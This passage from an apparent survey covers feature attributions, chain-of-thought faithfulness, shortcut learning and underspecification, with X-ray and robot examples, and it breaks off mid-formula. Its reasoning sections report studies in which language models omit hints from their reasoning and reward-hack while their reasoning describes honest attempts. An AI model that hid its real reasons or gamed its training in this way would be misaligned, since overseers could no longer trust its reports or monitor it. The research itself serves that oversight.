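| C | Rises to 0.5 at brightness 0.4, then stays level | 0.4 | 0 |

Networks A, B and C have the same attribution, but a slightly brighter letter would raise A's score, lower B's and leave C's unchanged. Networks can also respond in the same way to small changes in brightness yet have different attributions. For example, a network that matches A near brightness 0.6 but gives a score of 0.5 at brightness 0 has an attribution of 0.

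The theorem extends this to networks with many features. An engineer wants to decide between two descriptions of a network's behaviour near an image, for instance that it ignores the letter or that it responds to it. Let specificity be the lowest probability of a correct verdict on any network that fits the first description, and sensitivity the same for the second. If the engineer sees only a complete and linear attribution, then

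specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1.

Tossing a coin scores 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so the attribution is not guaranteed to do better than chance. The proof works by holding any given behaviour near the image fixed and adjusting the network elsewhere until the attribution has any chosen value.

The theorem assumes that the feature can vary continuously around its value in the image, and that the baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood in question, as a black image or a set of training images normally does. It also assumes that the class of possible networks is rich enough to combine the chosen behaviour near the image with simple, piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. Ordinary networks that replace negative numbers with zero can do this once they are moderately large.

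The result concerns the worst case, which training may rarely produce, so Bilodeau and colleagues tested the methods on trained networks, ten for each of eight standard data sets. They found the true answers by moving a feature up and down within 10 per cent of its range and recording the outputs. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing, both at whether increasing a feature would increase the output and at whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did better on simple tables of data, but on images every method was comparable to guessing. The image test was severe, since each feature was a single pixel and a user would normally care about a larger area, such as a letter.

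Attributions are still reliable for linear models, where a feature has the same effect everywhere. The gradient correctly predicts the effect of small enough changes, as it does in the table. An attribution is also a valid way to divide up the difference from a baseline, but people read more into it than that. For example, Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that concluded from near-zero Shapley values that certain eligibility rules had no effect on patients' survival, which does not follow. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question exactly and then running the model many times with the feature changed.

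Rankings of feature importance can also be unreliable when features are correlated. Suppose the letter and a faint pattern of scanner noise always occur together. Two training runs might produce equally accurate networks, one that uses the letter and one that uses the noise. A correct ranking would put the letter above the noise for the first network and below it for the second, so a ranking that stays the same is wrong about one of them. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking can order every feature while being both faithful to the model and stable across such models.

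### Reasons that a language model writes out

Many language models write a "chain of thought", a series of steps leading to the answer. One advantage over a heat map is that these steps can help cause the answer, because the model produces each new word from all the words before it. Researchers call the reasoning faithful if it matches the process that produced the answer.

The usual test of faithfulness adds a hint to a question the model has already answered. If a model chooses option A on a multiple-choice question, for example, researchers might add a line saying that a Stanford professor favours option C and run the model again. If the answer changes to C, they check whether the reasoning mentions the professor. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) introduced this approach. Its prompts either suggested an answer or included example questions in which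 the position of the correct option followed a pattern. The models' answers shifted towards the suggested options, but their reasoning gave other grounds and did not mention the cue.

Chen and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic applied the test to models trained to reason at length. Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me* that they used six kinds of hint on general-knowledge and graduate-level science questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. The unfaithful explanations were longer than the faithful ones, so readers could not take length as a sign of honesty. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) reports that models sometimes wrote that they saw no hint in the question but gave the hinted answer anyway.

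Even these rates were higher than those of earlier models. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) placed a black square beside the correct options in a set of easy examples, and then beside one option, possibly a wrong one, in the real question. When the square changed a model's answer, the best model without special training in reasoning mentioned it 3 per cent of the time. Three reasoning models mentioned it 17, 25 and 35 per cent of the time.

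Young repeated the test on 12 models with public weights, using six kinds of hint. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 of 41,832 runs. The share of these changed answers in which the reasoning acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent across the models, and a model's family and training predicted this share better than its size did. The type of hint also mattered. Young describes a separate study of DeepSeek-R1 in which the model's reasoning acknowledged 94.6 per cent of harmful hints but fewer than 2 per cent of helpful ones.

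These percentages depend on what researchers count as a mention. Three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. The percentages also depend on which text is examined, because many reasoning models write a long working text and then a shorter answer for the user. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports that a keyword count found acknowledgements of the hint in 87.5 per cent of the working texts, but in only 28.6 per cent of the answers. A hospital that received only the final answer would miss most of the acknowledgements.

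### Omitted reasons and unused reasons

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that the hint test confuses unfaithful reasoning with incomplete reasoning. An explanation can be accurate but incomplete, and no short text can describe everything a network computes. In their experiments on three small models, the hint test classed at least 80 per cent of the explanations as unfaithful. When they replaced the reasoning in those cases with three dots, more than 20 per cent of the answers changed in many settings, and 60 per cent changed in one, so the models had been using reasoning that never mentioned the hint.

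They also sampled many explanations for each question. For one model and the professor hint, the chance that at least one of 16 explanations mentioned the professor was close to 90 per cent. But a user normally reads only one explanation, and the chance that it mentions the hint could be much lower. If each explanation had an independent 13 per cent chance of mentioning the hint, the chance that at least one of 16 did so would be 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or about 89 per cent. For hints in the form of black squares or hidden data, extra samples made little difference.

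The distinction between omitted and false reasons is still fair, and it matters for how people use the text. According to Young's summary, Baker and colleagues argue that written reasoning can remain very informative for monitoring even when it does not fully match the computation. If a written plan mentions an intention to break a rule, a monitor can act on that without knowing whether the text is complete. But for someone who wants to rule out the influence of an unsuspected cue, an omission is as bad as a falsehood.

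Another kind of test checks whether the model used the steps it did write. In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) gave small language models lists of facts about invented names and questions that required two to six look-ups in a row. The model wrote down the name it found at each step. The researchers then changed one fact so that a step would give a different name and lead to a different, known final answer. They ran the model on the changed facts and copied its activations for the new name into the original run, at the place where the model had written the old name. If the final answer changed to the predicted one, the model had used the step.

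In a model with 4 billion weights, 76.9 per cent of the written reasoning steps passed the test. Copying the activations to a random place gave the predicted answer only 11.3 per cent of the time. The usual test, which edits the written name and lets the model continue, gave a higher figure, 88.2 per cent, on the same questions. The two tests differed by about 20 points on the easiest questions and 7 on the hardest. A smaller model, with 1.7 billion weights, used 68 per cent of its steps on two-step questions but only 30 per cent on six-step ones. At least on these artificial puzzles, the larger model therefore used most of its written reasoning to reach its answers, while much of the smaller model's went unused.

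A correct answer does not show that the reasoning behind it is faithful. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found that models tended to be less certain of unfaithful answers, particularly when an answer depended on different reasoning steps from the ones whose content supported it. The correlations ranged from 0.33 to 0.80, but faithfulness had no consistent link with whether the answers were right. This is a problem in medicine, where evaluators mostly grade the answer and the quality of the argument. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) calls faithfulness the clearest gap in current tests. The closest it found to a solution was a small study in which Afolabi and colleagues deleted reasoning steps one at a time and checked whether the answer to a medical multiple-choice question changed.

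### When training changes what the reasoning mentions

How far written reasoning can be trusted also depends on how the model was trained. Models in training sometimes find ways to score well without doing the task, such as writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem. Researchers call this reward hacking. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) on a small training run in which the scoring covered the model's written reasoning. Over the run, the use of hacking terms fell by 61 per cent, but the share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

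The run did not contribute to any production model. Signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26 per cent, so a monitor who counted mentions of hacking in the reasoning would have seen an improvement while the behaviour was getting worse. In a comparable run where the scoring did not include the reasoning, mentions stayed roughly constant, so pressure on the reasoning probably caused the drop in mentions.

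The same thing can happen when developers do not score the reasoning. When Chen and colleagues trained models in settings that rewarded the use of hints, the models learned to use them but mentioned them less than 2 per cent of the time. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports a similar effect from a common training term that keeps a model's outputs close to those of the original model. With this term, models learned to hack while their reasoning described an honest attempt at the problem. Developers therefore learn little from a low rate of admitted hacks unless they also know how often the hacks occur.

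### Judging an explanation by what it predicts

People can test an explanation without knowing what happened inside the network, because a good explanation should help them predict how the output will change when the input does. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated system built on this principle. The system runs a language model 30 times on each prompt, looks for odd behaviour, proposes causes and tests them by editing the prompt.

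In one case, the model Gemma 3 misread a line of code that picks a random number. The function took two inputs named "max" and "min", and with inputs of 10 and 2 it returned numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 runs. When the system renamed the inputs "a" and "b", which doesn't change what the code does, Gemma was wrong in only 1 of 30 runs, so the original names were causing the error. Nobody had planted this fault or suspected it in advance. An investigation of this kind costs about one or two dollars.

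Karvonen and colleagues then used the results to assess three tools that read a network's activations, including sparse autoencoders. They gave another AI model a transcript and a proposed edit, and asked it to predict whether the edit would change the behaviour. Access to the tools did not improve its predictions. The tools' outputs usually described both the edited feature and the behaviour, but one tool's outputs identified the feature as a cause of the behaviour in only 0.6 per cent of the cases where it was one.

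The same kinds of tool had helped in earlier "auditing games", in which researchers train a hidden behaviour into a model and investigators try to find it. But an implanted behaviour may be easier to detect than one that arose in ordinary training. Karvonen and colleagues also excluded tools that alter the network's activations, as the checks in circuit tracing do, because using such a tool could come close to running the experiment whose result it was supposed to predict.

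## How training picks up shortcuts

A classifier that identifies wolves by the snow behind them has learned a rule that fits its training photographs, because the wolves in them stood in snow. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) collects similar failures from many areas of deep learning and argues that they are often symptoms of one problem, which it calls shortcut learning.

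In one demonstration, a small network learned to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were always at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When position no longer depended on the type of object, it did no better than guessing, because it had learned positions instead of shapes.

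Geirhos and colleagues sort the possible rules by the tests they pass:

- *Non-solutions* fail even on the training data. "Call it a star if there is a white pixel" is one, since moons have white pixels too.
- *Overfitting rules* work on the training data but fail the held-out test. Memorising each training picture would be an example.
- *Shortcuts* pass the held-out test as well, but fail when conditions change. Position is a shortcut here, and so is counting white pixels, since the moons were smaller than the stars.
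- *The intended rule*, here shape, also works when the objects move or change size.

### Cows on grass and camels on sand

Suppose a developer has 1,000 photographs, half of cows and half of camels, and 95 per cent of them show the animal on its usual background. There are 475 cows on grass, 25 cows on sand, 475 camels on sand and 25 camels on grass. One network uses only the background, and labels grass "cow" and sand "camel". Another uses only the animal's shape. Some animals are partly hidden, so this network is right 93 per cent of the time, whatever the background.

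| Test images | Background rule | Shape rule |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out images with the same mix | 95% | 93% |
| Each animal equally often on grass and sand | 50% | 93% |
| Only cows at the beach | 0% | 93% |

A developer who chose the network with the better held-out score would choose the one that cannot recognise a cow at the beach. Real networks have made this mistake, and they have also identified animals that were not there. Geirhos and colleagues mention a network that labelled a green, hilly landscape with no animals as a herd of grazing sheep.

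### Why training prefers the background

The loss depends only on the answers, so it rewards any feature that predicts them. A common loss for one image is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the network gives to the correct answer. At the start *p* is about 0.5 for every image, and the average loss is 0.69. A network that uses only the background does best by giving a probability of 0.95 to the usual animal. Its average loss is then

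−0.95 ln 0.95 − 0.05 ln 0.05 ≈ 0.20,

which is 71 per cent lower, although the network has learned nothing about animals.

This success also weakens the push to learn anything else. With this loss, each image pushes the network towards a useful feature in proportion to 1 − *p*, the error that remains. If shape helps on every image, the total push towards it starts at 1,000 × 0.5 = 500. Once the network has learned the background, the push falls to 950 × 0.05 + 50 × 0.95 = 95, and half of that comes from the 50 photographs with unusual backgrounds. If every animal had been on its usual background, the network could have raised *p* to 0.99 on all the images, leaving a push of only 10.

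A push of 95 could still teach the network about shape if training went on long enough. But a large network can instead memorise 50 exceptions.

### Simple features first

One explanation for why the network learns the background before the shape is simplicity bias, a tendency of training to find simple rules. Earlier researchers had proposed this tendency as a reason why networks do well on new data. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, built artificial data to measure how strong it can be. They defined a feature as simpler if a boundary needs fewer straight pieces to separate the classes using that feature alone.

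Each example in one of their data sets was a list of 50 numbers. The first number followed a simple pattern, positive for one class and negative for the other. Each of the other 49 followed a more complex one, with the two classes alternating in five bands along its range. Any one of the 50 numbers was enough for perfect accuracy, but networks of several designs used only the first. When the researchers shuffled that number among the examples, the networks' accuracy fell to chance, while shuffling all the others changed nothing. The networks could learn the complex patterns, since they reached 100 per cent accuracy once the researchers removed the first number.

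Another experiment closely resembles the case of the cows and camels. The simple number now gave the right answer for only 95 per cent of the examples, while each complex number still gave it for all of them. Six networks trained on these data still ignored the complex numbers and scored about 95 per cent on the test. They got 98 to nearly 100 per cent of their training examples right, so they had evidently fitted most of the examples where the simple number was wrong without learning to use the complex numbers.

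Shah and colleagues found the same tendency in four standard image classifiers, using images that showed a handwritten 0 above a car or a handwritten 1 above a truck. The classifiers relied entirely on the digit, although one of these designs could tell cars from trucks with 95.4 per cent accuracy from the vehicle images alone.

The evidence comes from data that researchers constructed so they would know which feature was simpler. Earlier work used such data because nobody had a general and rigorous definition of a feature, as Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*. They supplied a definition and established the bias toward simpler features for networks with a single hidden layer (a layer between input and output). Shah and colleagues offer the reasonable hypothesis that misleading features in ordinary photographs are also the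 simpler ones.

### How a shortcut develops during training

The preference for a simple feature can weaken as training continues. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, trained networks to separate the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9 when their colour, red or green, was a misleading cue. The networks learned the colour quickly, and the digit became the dominant feature only later. The networks of Shah and colleagues never made this switch, so how long the preference lasts must depend on the data and the training.

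Li and colleagues found that adding random noise to the images strengthened the reliance on colour, perhaps because noise obscures shape more than colour. Training on smaller batches weakened it. A computer usually estimates each training step from a small random batch of examples, and smaller batches make the steps more erratic. They explain the effect with a model in which some examples pull the weights towards one feature and others pull them towards the other. They prove that steps based on the whole data set favour the shortcut, while steps based on small batches favour the intended feature. The proof assumes that the network already contains a separate part for each feature, which may not be true of real networks.

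If a shortcut occupied one layer, an engineer might be able to retrain that layer and keep the rest. In *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025) investigated whether shortcuts are confined to particular layers. They trained one copy of a network on clean images and another on images with a misleading cue, such as a faint digit in the corner that nearly always matched the label. They also trained hybrids, in which some layers learned from the clean images and the others from the misleading ones, and tested every network on clean images.

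Suppose the clean copy makes errors on 10 per cent of the test images and the misled copy on 40 per cent. Two hybrids show what the early layers contribute to the difference:

- One hybrid has misled early layers and clean later layers, and its error rate is 16 per cent. The early layers have lost some of the information needed for the intended rule, which costs 6 points.
- The other has clean early layers and misled later layers, and its error rate is 20 per cent. The misled copy's rate is 20 points higher, so its early layers must make the cue easier for later layers to use.

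Tsoy and Konstantinov divided each of four network designs into six blocks of layers and tested them on three sets of images. No single block accounted for the whole increase in errors. The early layers mostly encoded the misleading cue, while the later ones mostly lost the features needed for the intended rule. The pattern varied widely with the images and the design, so a repair to certain layers of one network may not work on another.

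### Pneumonia detectors that recognised the hospital

Chest X-rays provide some of the best evidence that shortcuts arise without anyone planting them. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 X-rays from three American hospital systems. The reports indicated pneumonia for 34.2 per cent of the X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital, but for only 1.2 per cent of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0 per cent of those from a network in Indiana.

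The researchers trained a network on X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH and measured its AUC, the probability that it scores a random X-ray with pneumonia higher than a random one without it. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The network's AUC was 0.931 on held-out X-rays from the two training hospitals and 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. Ranking patients only by hospital gave an AUC of 0.861 on the held-out X-rays from the training hospitals.

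The network's AUC was also lower on each training hospital alone, at 0.805 for Mount Sinai and 0.733 for the NIH. Knowing the hospital cannot help rank patients within it, so these figures better measure how well the network read lungs. The high combined score was already misleading before the Indiana result revealed the problem.

A separate network, trained to identify which hospital an X-ray came from, was right about 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images and 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai. One strong clue was a metal token that technicians place beside the patient to mark left or right. But covering the token would not have removed the shortcut. When the researchers divided each of 100 NIH images into 49 regions, the network could identify the hospital with at least 95 per cent certainty from any one of an average of 36 regions.

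To check that the difference in pneumonia rates caused the problem, Zech and colleagues assembled new training sets with 10,000 patients from each hospital. They kept the overall rate at 5 per cent but varied how the cases were divided between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai and the NIH | AUC, training hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% and 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% and 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
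| 9.9% and 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

As the hospital became a stronger predictor of the diagnosis, the network did better on the held-out test and worse in Indiana. Reversing the hospitals' pneumonia rates gave the same pattern. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 of the X-rays there showed pneumonia, and the hospitals also labelled their images by different methods. Still, the gap appeared only when the rates at the training hospitals differed, which is strong evidence that this difference caused it.

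Training and using the software in one hospital might not avoid the problem. At Mount Sinai, a network could tell portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department with 100 per cent accuracy. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1 per cent, against 32.8 per cent in the emergency department).

### COVID-19 detectors that read the markers

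Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers reported many networks that could detect the disease on chest X-rays. Their training data often came from two sources, one with only COVID-19 patients and one with only other patients. Any systematic difference between the sources then perfectly predicted the disease.

In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020; journal version 2021), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee rebuilt networks that detect COVID-19 in X-rays to find out what they had learned. The positive images were 408 X-rays from scientific publications and websites, and the negative ones came from an NIH collection of 112,120. The networks performed well on held-out images but lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from Valencia in Spain. Networks trained on the Valencia X-rays, whose positive and negative images came from the same region, still did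 well there and poorly on the first collection.

DeGrave and colleagues considered other explanations for the gap. Simpler networks showed the same gap. It also remained when the researchers counted an X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, which ruled out that the networks failed merely because some infected patients had normal lungs.

Heat maps often highlighted the markers for left and right, so the researchers swapped the markers between a positive and a negative image. The network's predicted odds of COVID-19 fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive image and rose by a factor of about a million for the negative one. Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top of an image, where they tended to appear in the positive images, also raised the predicted odds.

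Half of the performance survived in Valencia, but some of that half also came from shortcuts. Networks could still recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at new hospitals, and either can be related to who has COVID-19. DeGrave and colleagues concluded that only a minority of the performance came from signs of the disease. DeGrave told the University of Washington's Allen School (2021) that clinicians probably used these detectors rarely or not at all.

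### Robots that follow the camera angle

Shortcuts also affect current models that combine vision and language. A vision-language-action model controls a robot using camera images and a written instruction. In *When Listening Becomes Easier*, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) trained several such models on two simulated tasks, each always shown from its own camera angle. A model could tell from the angle which task to do, without using the instruction.

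The researchers then paired the instruction for one task with the camera angle of the other. When the angles differed most, a model called π₀ attempted the task that matched the angle in 99 per cent of trials and never completed the one instructed. SmolVLA, a much smaller model, never attempted the task that matched the angle, but it completed the instructed task in only 10 per cent of trials. Both had trained on the same demonstrations, so the data alone did not determine whether a model took the shortcut. Replacing the vision-language model inside SmolVLA with another was enough to produce shortcuts, even when the replacement scored higher on general benchmarks.

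### Whether "shortcut" only means a rule people dislike

A sceptic could say that these networks did what they were trained to do and that "shortcut" is just a name for a rule people dislike. Nothing in the pictures of stars and moons shows that answers should be based on shape rather than position. Geirhos and colleagues accept that the intended rule is "in the eye of the beholder".

Geirhos and colleagues count a rule as a shortcut only if it fails under stated conditions, not merely because people dislike it. If a developer says that a classifier must recognise cows on any background, anyone can test whether it does. They ask that such a test differ clearly from the training data and have a well-defined correct answer, which rules out asking a network to name the object in white noise. They also point out that people may want a medical network to do better than humans, so a rule is not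 a shortcut just because no doctor uses it.

People still have to choose the test conditions, and a poor choice can hide a shortcut. Zech and colleagues give the example of a collapsed lung, which doctors often treat by inserting a tube into the chest. A network that detects the tube could score well at every hospital, because treated patients have the tube wherever they are. But it could miss collapsed lungs in emergency patients who haven't been treated yet. Testing the network on untreated patients would reveal this fault, which a test at a new hospital would not.

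Some researchers prefer to define a shortcut as a feature whose link to the label is not causal, one of three definitions that Li and colleagues found in the literature. The chest tube would count as a shortcut under this definition without any test, because the tube is a result of the diagnosis. But applying the definition requires knowing the causes, which is difficult when the feature is a faint pattern across the whole image. The definition by failure is easier to apply, as long as people specify the conditions.

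### What remedies achieve

The most direct remedy is to collect data in which the cue does not predict the answer. In the experiment by Zech and colleagues, giving both hospitals the same pneumonia rate closed the gap, and the AUC in Indiana was 0.732, compared with 0.641 when the rates were most uneven. With equal rates, the network scored modestly everywhere, which was a more accurate measure of what it could do.

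Balancing existing data can mean discarding most of it. In the cow and camel example, a balanced set would contain 25 photographs of each combination of animal and background, so the developer would have to discard 900 of the 1,000. Counting each unusual photograph 19 times would avoid discarding any, but the training set would still have only 25 different photographs of cows on sand. The COVID-19 data had no unusual images to count more heavily, because no source had both positive and negative images. Janizek told the Allen School that existing techniques for reducing such associations do not work when the association is perfect.

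In Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, DeGrave and Janizek recommend that each hospital contribute X-rays of patients with and without the disease. They had audited hundreds of models, and Janizek said that better data made a sizeable difference while new network designs had a limited effect.

Developers can also check data before training. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each detect one property of an image, such as its sharpness. If such a network can separate the positive X-rays from the negative ones, the data contain a shortcut. The check found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in a widely used COVID-19 collection, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. It can detect only shortcuts based on properties that someone has thought to test.

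Adding more data of the same kind rarely helps, because the new images usually contain the same associations. Very large and varied collections do better, but *Comparative Vision Science*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, reports that networks still need examples from a particular domain, such as sketches, to do well on it. Shah and colleagues tried two standard ways to make networks more reliable, combining the answers of several networks and training on inputs altered to cause mistakes. Both helped a little, but the networks still ignored every complex feature.

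Gerigk and colleagues had more success with a method they call task scrubbing. During training, a small additional network learns to identify the task from the robot model's visual features, while the model's visual layers adjust to make it fail. Because the visual features keep changing, the written instruction becomes a more stable signal of the task. The table gives average results for three models over three training runs each, before and after scrubbing.

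| Model | Followed the camera angle when it conflicted with the instruction | Completed the requested task when they conflicted | Completed the requested task when they agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 0% → 0% | 10% → 73% | 62% → 74% |
| π₀ | 99% → 0% | 0% → 48% | 70% → 69% |
| π₀.₅ | 100% → 28% | 0% → 28% | 66% → 45% |

The average for π₀.₅ hides a failed run, in which the model still followed the camera angle about 90 per cent of the time. On a physical robot, where the misleading cues were the colour of a cup and a towel in the background, scrubbing raised one model's success from 0 to 100 per cent when the cues conflicted with the instruction. But the researchers trained that model only once with scrubbing and once without.

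These experiments involved only two tasks. Gerigk and colleagues also had to set the strength of the scrubbing separately for each model, based on its results when the cue and the instruction conflicted. They have no reliable way to set it from ordinary results, so a developer using the method must already know about the cue and be able to test the model without the cue.

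## Why a good test score can hide failures

A held-out test does not check which rule a network uses, and two rules can earn the same score. In the cow and camel example, the shape rule scored two points less than the background rule. If the photographs had shown more of each animal, the two rules might have tied. Something unrelated to the score or to cows would then have determined which rule the network learned.

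### Networks that differ only by chance

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different networks with nearly equal held-out scores. When a shortcut scores better than the intended rule, every network from the same procedure should have the same fault, but when the two score equally well, the fault can differ from one training run to the next.

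A simple model of an epidemic, which D'Amour and colleagues use as a warm-up, has the same problem with only two adjustable numbers. One is β, the rate at which an infected person infects others, and the other is D, the number of days that a person stays infectious. At the start, when almost everyone can still catch the disease, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D per day. Early case counts reveal this difference but not the two numbers behind it. For example, β = 0.3 with D = 10 and β = 0.7 with D = 2 both give a growth rate of 0.2. The model's equations imply that the share of people infected at the peak is

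1 − (1 + ln βD)/(βD),

which is 30 per cent if people stay infectious for ten days and 4.5 per cent if they stay infectious for two. Someone who fits the model to early cases could end up with either forecast, depending on the value of D at which the computer starts its search.

A deep network has millions of adjustable numbers, so many more ties are possible. The random seed is a number that fixes the computer's random choices in training, such as the initial weights and the order of the examples. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and changed only the seed. They also trained 30 copies of BiT, a larger network that had already learned from a much bigger collection. They tested all the copies on ordinary held-out photographs, on distorted versions of them, and on ObjectNet, a set of photographs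 of objects in varied settings and positions. The table gives the average accuracy and, in brackets, the standard deviation across copies in percentage points.

| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary held-out photographs | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Coarse pixels | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
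| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

Most copies of ResNet-50 scored between 75.7 and 76.1 per cent on ordinary photographs, but between about 15 and 24.5 per cent on photographs with coarse pixels (two standard deviations either side of the average). A copy's score on ordinary photographs did little to predict its score on distorted images. On average, two copies of ResNet-50 gave different answers for 16 per cent of the ordinary photographs and 51 per cent of those in ObjectNet.

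Still, the differences between copies are small compared with the losses they all share. Coarse pixels lowered ResNet-50's score by an average of 56 points, and a developer could not have avoided most of that loss by trying another seed. D'Amour and colleagues point out that the seed is only one of many arbitrary choices in training, and they expect that varying others, such as the step size, would produce a much wider range of networks with equal scores.

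Their medical example is a network that looks for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, in photographs of the retina. Such a network could help clinics with too few doctors, but those clinics may use different cameras. The researchers trained ten copies that differed only in their random starting weights at the last stage of training. They tested them on 3,712 standard photographs and on 287 from a type of camera absent from the training data. AUCs varied more from copy to copy on the new camera. Small test sets produce more variation anyway, but the researchers calculated that a difference this large would arise by chance less than 1 per cent of the time.

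Choosing the copy with the best held-out score can mean choosing the one that does worst on other data. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, trained a speech recognition model six times on 460 hours of audiobook recordings. Every run began from the same weights, so the random seed could affect little more than the order of the recordings and which units the computer randomly switched off during training. The share of words the model got wrong differed between runs by only 0.04 percentage points on held-out audiobooks, but by 8.57 points on Common Voice, a collection of volunteers' recordings. The run that scored best on the audiobooks was the worst on Common Voice. The seed also changed how unequally the model performed across groups of speakers.

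Larger and more varied training sets reduce this variation. When Ginjala and colleagues used 960 hours of more varied speech, the seed still had an effect, but a much smaller one. Going through the 460 hours three times instead of once did not help. Larger models may also be more consistent. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the probabilities that language models with different seeds gave to the next word. After diverging, the larger models became more alike again late in training, but the smaller ones never did. The models also agreed less reliably on rare words than on common ones, so chance may still matter most in unusual cases.

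Copies of the same network design with similar overall accuracy can behave differently on individual images. In *Large behavioral differences among deep neural networks that share the same architecture*, Fung, Ratan Murty and Rahnev (2025) trained networks to name objects, read digits and judge the tilt of striped patterns. They trained between 20 and 60 copies of each design, one for each person in a matching experiment. On new images, some copies were reliably more accurate than others or consistently favoured certain answers. When the copies' responses, confidence and reaction times were compared image by image, the average correlation between copies ranged from 0.203 to 0.836, where 1 would mean the same pattern across images.

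Test results apply only to the trained network that was tested, not to every network with the same design. If a vendor retrains a hospital's X-ray classifier, even on the same data, the hospital needs to test it again because it is a new network.

### Patients hidden in an average

A network can also fail consistently on one group of patients while its average score stays high. Zech and colleagues had warned that a network might detect collapsed lungs by recognizing the tube doctors insert to treat them. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) found evidence of this in a network Zech had trained on the NIH X-rays.

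A radiologist reviewed the network's errors and noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it had missed had no chest drain, the tube used to treat the condition. The radiologist then checked every test image for a drain and found one in about 80 per cent of the collapsed lung cases. The network's AUC for collapsed lungs was 0.87 overall, but 0.94 for those with a drain and 0.77 for those without. When the network flagged a collapsed lung, it was right 90 per cent of the time if there was a drain and 60 per cent if there was not. It therefore did worse on the patients who most needed a diagnosis, since an untreated collapsed lung can kill, while a treated one is usually not dangerous.

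An invented example shows how the average hides this. A test set contains 1,000 collapsed lungs, of which doctors have already treated 800. Two networks detect the following numbers:

| Network | Treated (800) | Untreated (200) | All (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 760 (95%) | 110 (55%) | 870 (87%) |
| B | 680 (85%) | 180 (90%) | 860 (86%) |

A developer who compared the totals would choose network A, which misses 90 untreated patients, over network B, which misses 20. The total is also a poor measure of improvement, because treated patients make up four times as much of it as untreated ones. If A learned to detect every treated case, its total would rise to 91 per cent, but it would detect no more of the patients who still needed a diagnosis.

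Oakden-Rayner and colleagues use the term "hidden stratification" for important subgroups that nobody has labelled in the data. Shortcuts are only one reason networks do badly on these subgroups. A network for detecting hip fractures had an AUC of 0.994 and detected 98.1 per cent of all fractures, but only 90.0 per cent of the subtle ones. Only 38 of the 643 fractures were subtle, so missing a few of them barely changed the overall detection rate. Subtle fractures are probably also the ones a busy doctor is most likely to miss.

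### Confidence scores under new conditions

A hospital could tolerate more errors if low confidence scores marked the doubtful cases for a doctor to check. A network's confidence is the probability that it gives to its chosen answer. It is calibrated if the answers with 90 per cent confidence are right 90 per cent of the time, and likewise for every other level. A common measure of the mismatch is the expected calibration error (ECE). Engineers sort the answers into groups with similar confidence and calculate

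ECE = Σ (nᵦ/n) |accuracyᵦ − confidenceᵦ|,

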